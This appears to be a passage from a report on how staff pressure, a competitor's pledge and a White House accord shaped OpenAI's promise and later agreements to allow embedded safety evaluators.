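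Altman had a simpler motive to promise evaluators, because his main competitor had just done so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks". Those discussions must have started before Coxon resigned and may have included some OpenAI employees who signed the July letter, but Altman did not say who took part or what persuaded him.

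In his second essay, Amodei describes another way staff influence companies. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in believing this, and he gives no example involving evaluators. If he is right, some of the pressure on OpenAI came from researchers who privately turned down its job offers.

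Employees asked most directly for embedded evaluators in October, when Korbak, Balesni and Wang urged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, then signed the narrower agreements five weeks later. Those agreements took weeks to negotiate, so the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on the day of signing can hardly have prompted them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the September White House accord. thezvi noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires only independent assessment of safety controls, which OpenAI can provide without giving anyone the access an employee has.
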